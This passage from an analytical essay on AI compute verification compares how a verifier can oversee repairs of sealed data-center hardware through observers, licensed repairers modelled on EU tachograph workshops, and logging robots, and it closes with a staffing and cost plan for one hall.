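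During such a large opening, dozens of racks would be open at once, and an operator could time a violation for when the observers are busiest. The verifier should limit the number of open racks to the number its observers can watch, even if the opening takes longer.

Servers waiting for repair need watching too. If 750 are out of service and each has seven working GPUs, the operator has 5,250 usable GPUs that it has declared broken and could secretly turn back on. A technician could disconnect each server's power cable while an observer watches and seals the socket, but that would require opening a sealed unit for every failure. It would be easier to put a remotely controlled power switch outside each sealed unit, with a meter that the verifier trusts.

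A site would still need someone who could respond between planned openings, because leaks and failures of shared equipment can't wait. Hyrax doesn't reduce work on networks, power or cooling, and server repairs account for only about half of technicians' hours at Azure.

### Licensed repairers

For those repairs, the verifier could license an independent company to open the equipment, fix it, reseal it and log the work. The verifier would audit the company instead of attending each job. Several industries already use this arrangement where there is too much equipment for officials to inspect every repair.

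The tachograph is probably the closest precedent. It records how long a truck or bus driver has been driving, so that police can enforce limits on working hours. Truck owners can make more money if drivers break those limits, and they also hire the workshops that maintain the tachographs. An AI operator would have the same conflict of interest if it chose and paid its own repairer.

In the European Union, Regulation 165/2014 allows only approved workshops, fitters and vehicle manufacturers to install or repair tachographs. They must check that the device works and then seal it with their own registered mark, which lets an inspector trace a bad seal to the business that applied it. A workshop must inspect each tachograph at least every two years. National authorities must audit the workshops' procedures every two years and carry out unannounced technical audits of at least 10% of workshops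 each year. They can withdraw approval from a workshop that breaks the rules.

This system covers millions of vehicles, and people still cheat. In one well-known trick, a magnet placed on the vehicle's motion sensor makes the tachograph record a rest while the truck is being driven, and no seal has to be broken. Some owners have had hidden switches or altered sensors fitted, sometimes with a workshop's help. Nobody knows how common tampering is, because roadside checks reveal only the kinds that officers recognise.

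Regulators responded by adding evidence that doesn't depend on the workshop. Newer tachographs check the motion sensor's readings against a second source of movement data and record satellite positions. They can also send a short report to an officer as the truck drives past, which helps the officer decide whether to stop it. A data center could use power meters and network monitors in the same way. If a licensed repairer reported replacing a fan, and the rack then drew enough extra power for eight more GPUs, the verifier would know to inspect that rack.

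Under German rules on measuring instruments, an authorised repairer can fix an instrument such as a fuel pump, put its own mark on it and return it to use before officials verify it again. A data center could use provisional seals in the same way. A repaired rack could return to use immediately under the repairer's seal, but the verifier would treat it as unverified until an observer had checked it.

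Licensing would be cheap for the verifier. Re-verifying 10% of 60 repairs a day, with two people spending two hours on each, would take about five full-time staff. The operator would pay for the repairs, ideally through a common fund like the one for observers. Server makers might be good candidates for a license because their technicians already know the hardware and do some of the repairs, but they also want the operator to keep buying from them.

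The threat of losing a license deters businesses better than it deters states. Suppose a license is worth $20 million to a company, the verifier checks 10% of its repairs, and each check detects tampering half the time. The company then has a 5% chance of losing its license over one dishonest repair, an expected loss of $1 million. Few truck owners would pay a workshop that much to alter a tachograph, but a state that had spent billions of dollars on AI might readily pay it.

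A state may not have to pay a licensed repairer to cheat. It could order a domestic company to cooperate, or threaten the families of a foreign company's employees. A licensed repairer is therefore more independent than the operator's own technicians, but less so than the verifier's observers. Licensed repairers seem suitable for repairing plain fans and power supplies, where one dishonest job would do little harm, but not for repairing the monitoring equipment.

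### Robots that record their work

A robot can't take a bribe or get bored, and it can record every movement it makes. Microsoft and Meta have been testing robots for data center repairs, though mainly to save time and labour.

*Self-maintaining [networked] systems* (Hong, Sarantopoulos and colleagues, 2024) describes Microsoft's early robots for working on transceivers, the small plug-in modules that connect a network cable to a switch or server. One robot reaches between the cables, grips a transceiver and reseats it. Another detaches the cable, photographs the ends of its optical fibres and cleans off any dirt. Reseating and cleaning are both common repairs, and the two robots together can complete a cleaning in a few minutes. If the cleaning robot can't confirm that a part is clean, it requests human help.

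The paper defines five levels of automation, from level 0, where technicians do everything, to level 4, where robots do every repair without supervision. Microsoft was exploring robots between levels 2 and 3, which could do certain tasks by themselves with some human supervision. They could replace a transceiver but did not lay new fibre, whereas a technician may have to replace the whole cable if reseating and cleaning don't fix a link.

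Microsoft has since made progress with crowded equipment. *CRAFT*, a page about its robotics project, reports that a robot can remove and replace all the connectors on a switch for Nvidia's GB200 system. In other experiments, one robot arm pushed cables aside with a chopstick-like tool while a second arm inserted a transceiver. These were demonstrations, so they give little evidence of how often the robots would fail over a year in a working data center.

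Meta's trials are closer to everyday use. According to TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026), which draws on *WIRED* reporting, Meta has been testing two robots with two arms each for cabling work in Altoona, Iowa, since June 2025. It is also testing an arm that turns servers off and on. At an Ohio site, it is trying robots that reseat components. TechRadar's *Meta is testing robot arms inside data centers* describes this type of robot as an arm on a machine like a scissor lift.

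The cabling robots are slower than technicians and work under supervision. Meta has acknowledged internally that its robots can't yet handle the intensive cabling of Nvidia's GB300 systems, which are among the machines a verifier would most want to monitor. Workers also complain about the time robots spend charging. One worker guessed that a successful cabling robot could remove up to 80% of the work in some roles, but no such robot exists yet. Helen Oleynikova, who runs another robotics company, told *WIRED* that the field has many pilots and demonstrations but "no provable working solution".

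For now, robots could do only a small part of the work. Repairs to network links account for about 2 to 27 of the 16 to 160 daily openings in the earlier estimate, and robots can do only some of these repairs. None of these reports describes a robot that replaces a GPU tray, which is heavy and may have coolant hoses attached.

A robot's limits can help a verifier. A technician who comes to clean a transceiver could also open a server or touch a camera, but a small robot on a rail that can grip only transceivers would have great difficulty doing either. If such robots handled most of the cabling, a hall could stay closed to people for longer, and anyone who entered would be easier to notice.

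The records could also be more detailed than an observer's notes. Hong and colleagues point out that a robot that plans its cable movements has data on which cables it will touch and how much force it applies. The verifier could compare this record with the wiring plan and review only the repairs that don't match.

But the operator owns the robot and its log. If it also controls the software, it could make the robot move a cable and record that it had cleaned one. Hong and colleagues list the security threats from robotics as a subject for further research, but they mean threats from attackers, not from a dishonest owner. The verifier would have to check the robot's software and seal its computer, much as it would for a server. The verifier would also need a camera that the robot doesn't control and a list of everyone who can operate the robot remotely.

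Even a robot that has not been tampered with and keeps an accurate log can install an altered part. Microsoft's researchers suggest that their robots could carry spare transceivers. An operator could load altered ones before the robot entered the hall, and the robot would record a successful repair. The verifier would therefore have to control the stock of parts, for example by filling the robot's magazine from sealed spares.

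The main advantage is that the verifier's work would depend on the number of robots rather than repairs. Checking 20 robots every month would take 240 checks a year, while the site might have 21,900 openings. The drawback is a version of the common-mode error that Sagan described. One dishonest observer can affect a few hundred repairs a year, but one malicious software update could affect every repair by every robot. The verifier should still reopen a random sample of the equipment the robots have worked on.

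Robots might also increase the number of repairs. Hong and colleagues suggest that if several links on a switch recover after reseating, a robot could reseat all the others during a quiet period to prevent failures. This is sensible maintenance, but the verifier would have to account for many more events. Robots break down as well, and a technician who repairs one inside a sealed hall needs an observer.

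### A plan for one hall

These methods work better together because they suit different repairs. A hall with 2,500 servers (20,000 GPUs), one fifth of the site with 60 openings a day, would have 12 openings a day. Suppose eight are for servers that can wait, three are for minor parts and links within a group of chips, and one is for something critical.

| Work | Openings a day | Who does it, and when | What the verifier does |
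|---|---|---|---|
| GPU trays and other server parts | 8 | The operator's technicians, every two weeks | Watches every repair |
| Plain fans, power supplies and links within a group of chips | 3 | A licensed repairer or a robot, within a day or so | Re-verifies a random 26 of the 90 each month |
| Links between groups, monitoring equipment and leaks | 1 | A technician from the operator or verifier, as soon as possible | Watches every repair, or re-verifies after an emergency |

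Each tray would need its own seal so that a licensed repairer replacing a fan couldn't also reach the GPUs. The repairer or robot would log each job in a mailbox before the two sides drew that day's part of the monthly sample. By the IAEA's formula, if nine of 90 jobs are bad, checking 26 gives about a 95% chance of catching at least one, assuming that a check always detects a bad job.

Every two weeks, about 112 servers, or 4.5% of the hall, would be waiting for repair. Technicians would replace the failed trays with sealed spares and diagnose the failed ones later, so they would not have to reopen a rack several times for one fault. Fourteen visiting observers, working in seven pairs, could watch all 112 repairs in four days. Over a year, these visits would take about as much work as seven full-time staff can do. Keeping one resident pair on duty around the clock would require another ten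 staff. That pair could attend the critical repairs and do the random checks.

That makes 17 staff, compared with about 30 to cover every opening as it happens. If each costs $250,000 a year, the verifier would save a little over $3 million a year. However, an average of 56 servers would be out of service, compared with about 24 if each repair took three days. The 32 extra idle servers would cost the operator nearly $2 million a year, so the combined saving is modest. The operator might care more about having outsiders near its open servers on four days in every fourteen instead of every day.

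The resident pair is hard to cut further because nobody knows when a critical repair will come, even though one a day needs only two hours of their time. A neighbouring hall could share the pair if both halls didn't often need them at the same time.

A single altered part would be easiest to hide in the minor repairs. If one of the month's 90 jobs involved a bad transceiver, there would be only a 29% chance of that job being in the sample, and even then the observers might not recognise the part. The repairer and the robots should therefore take every transceiver from a stock that the verifier has sampled and both sides have sealed.
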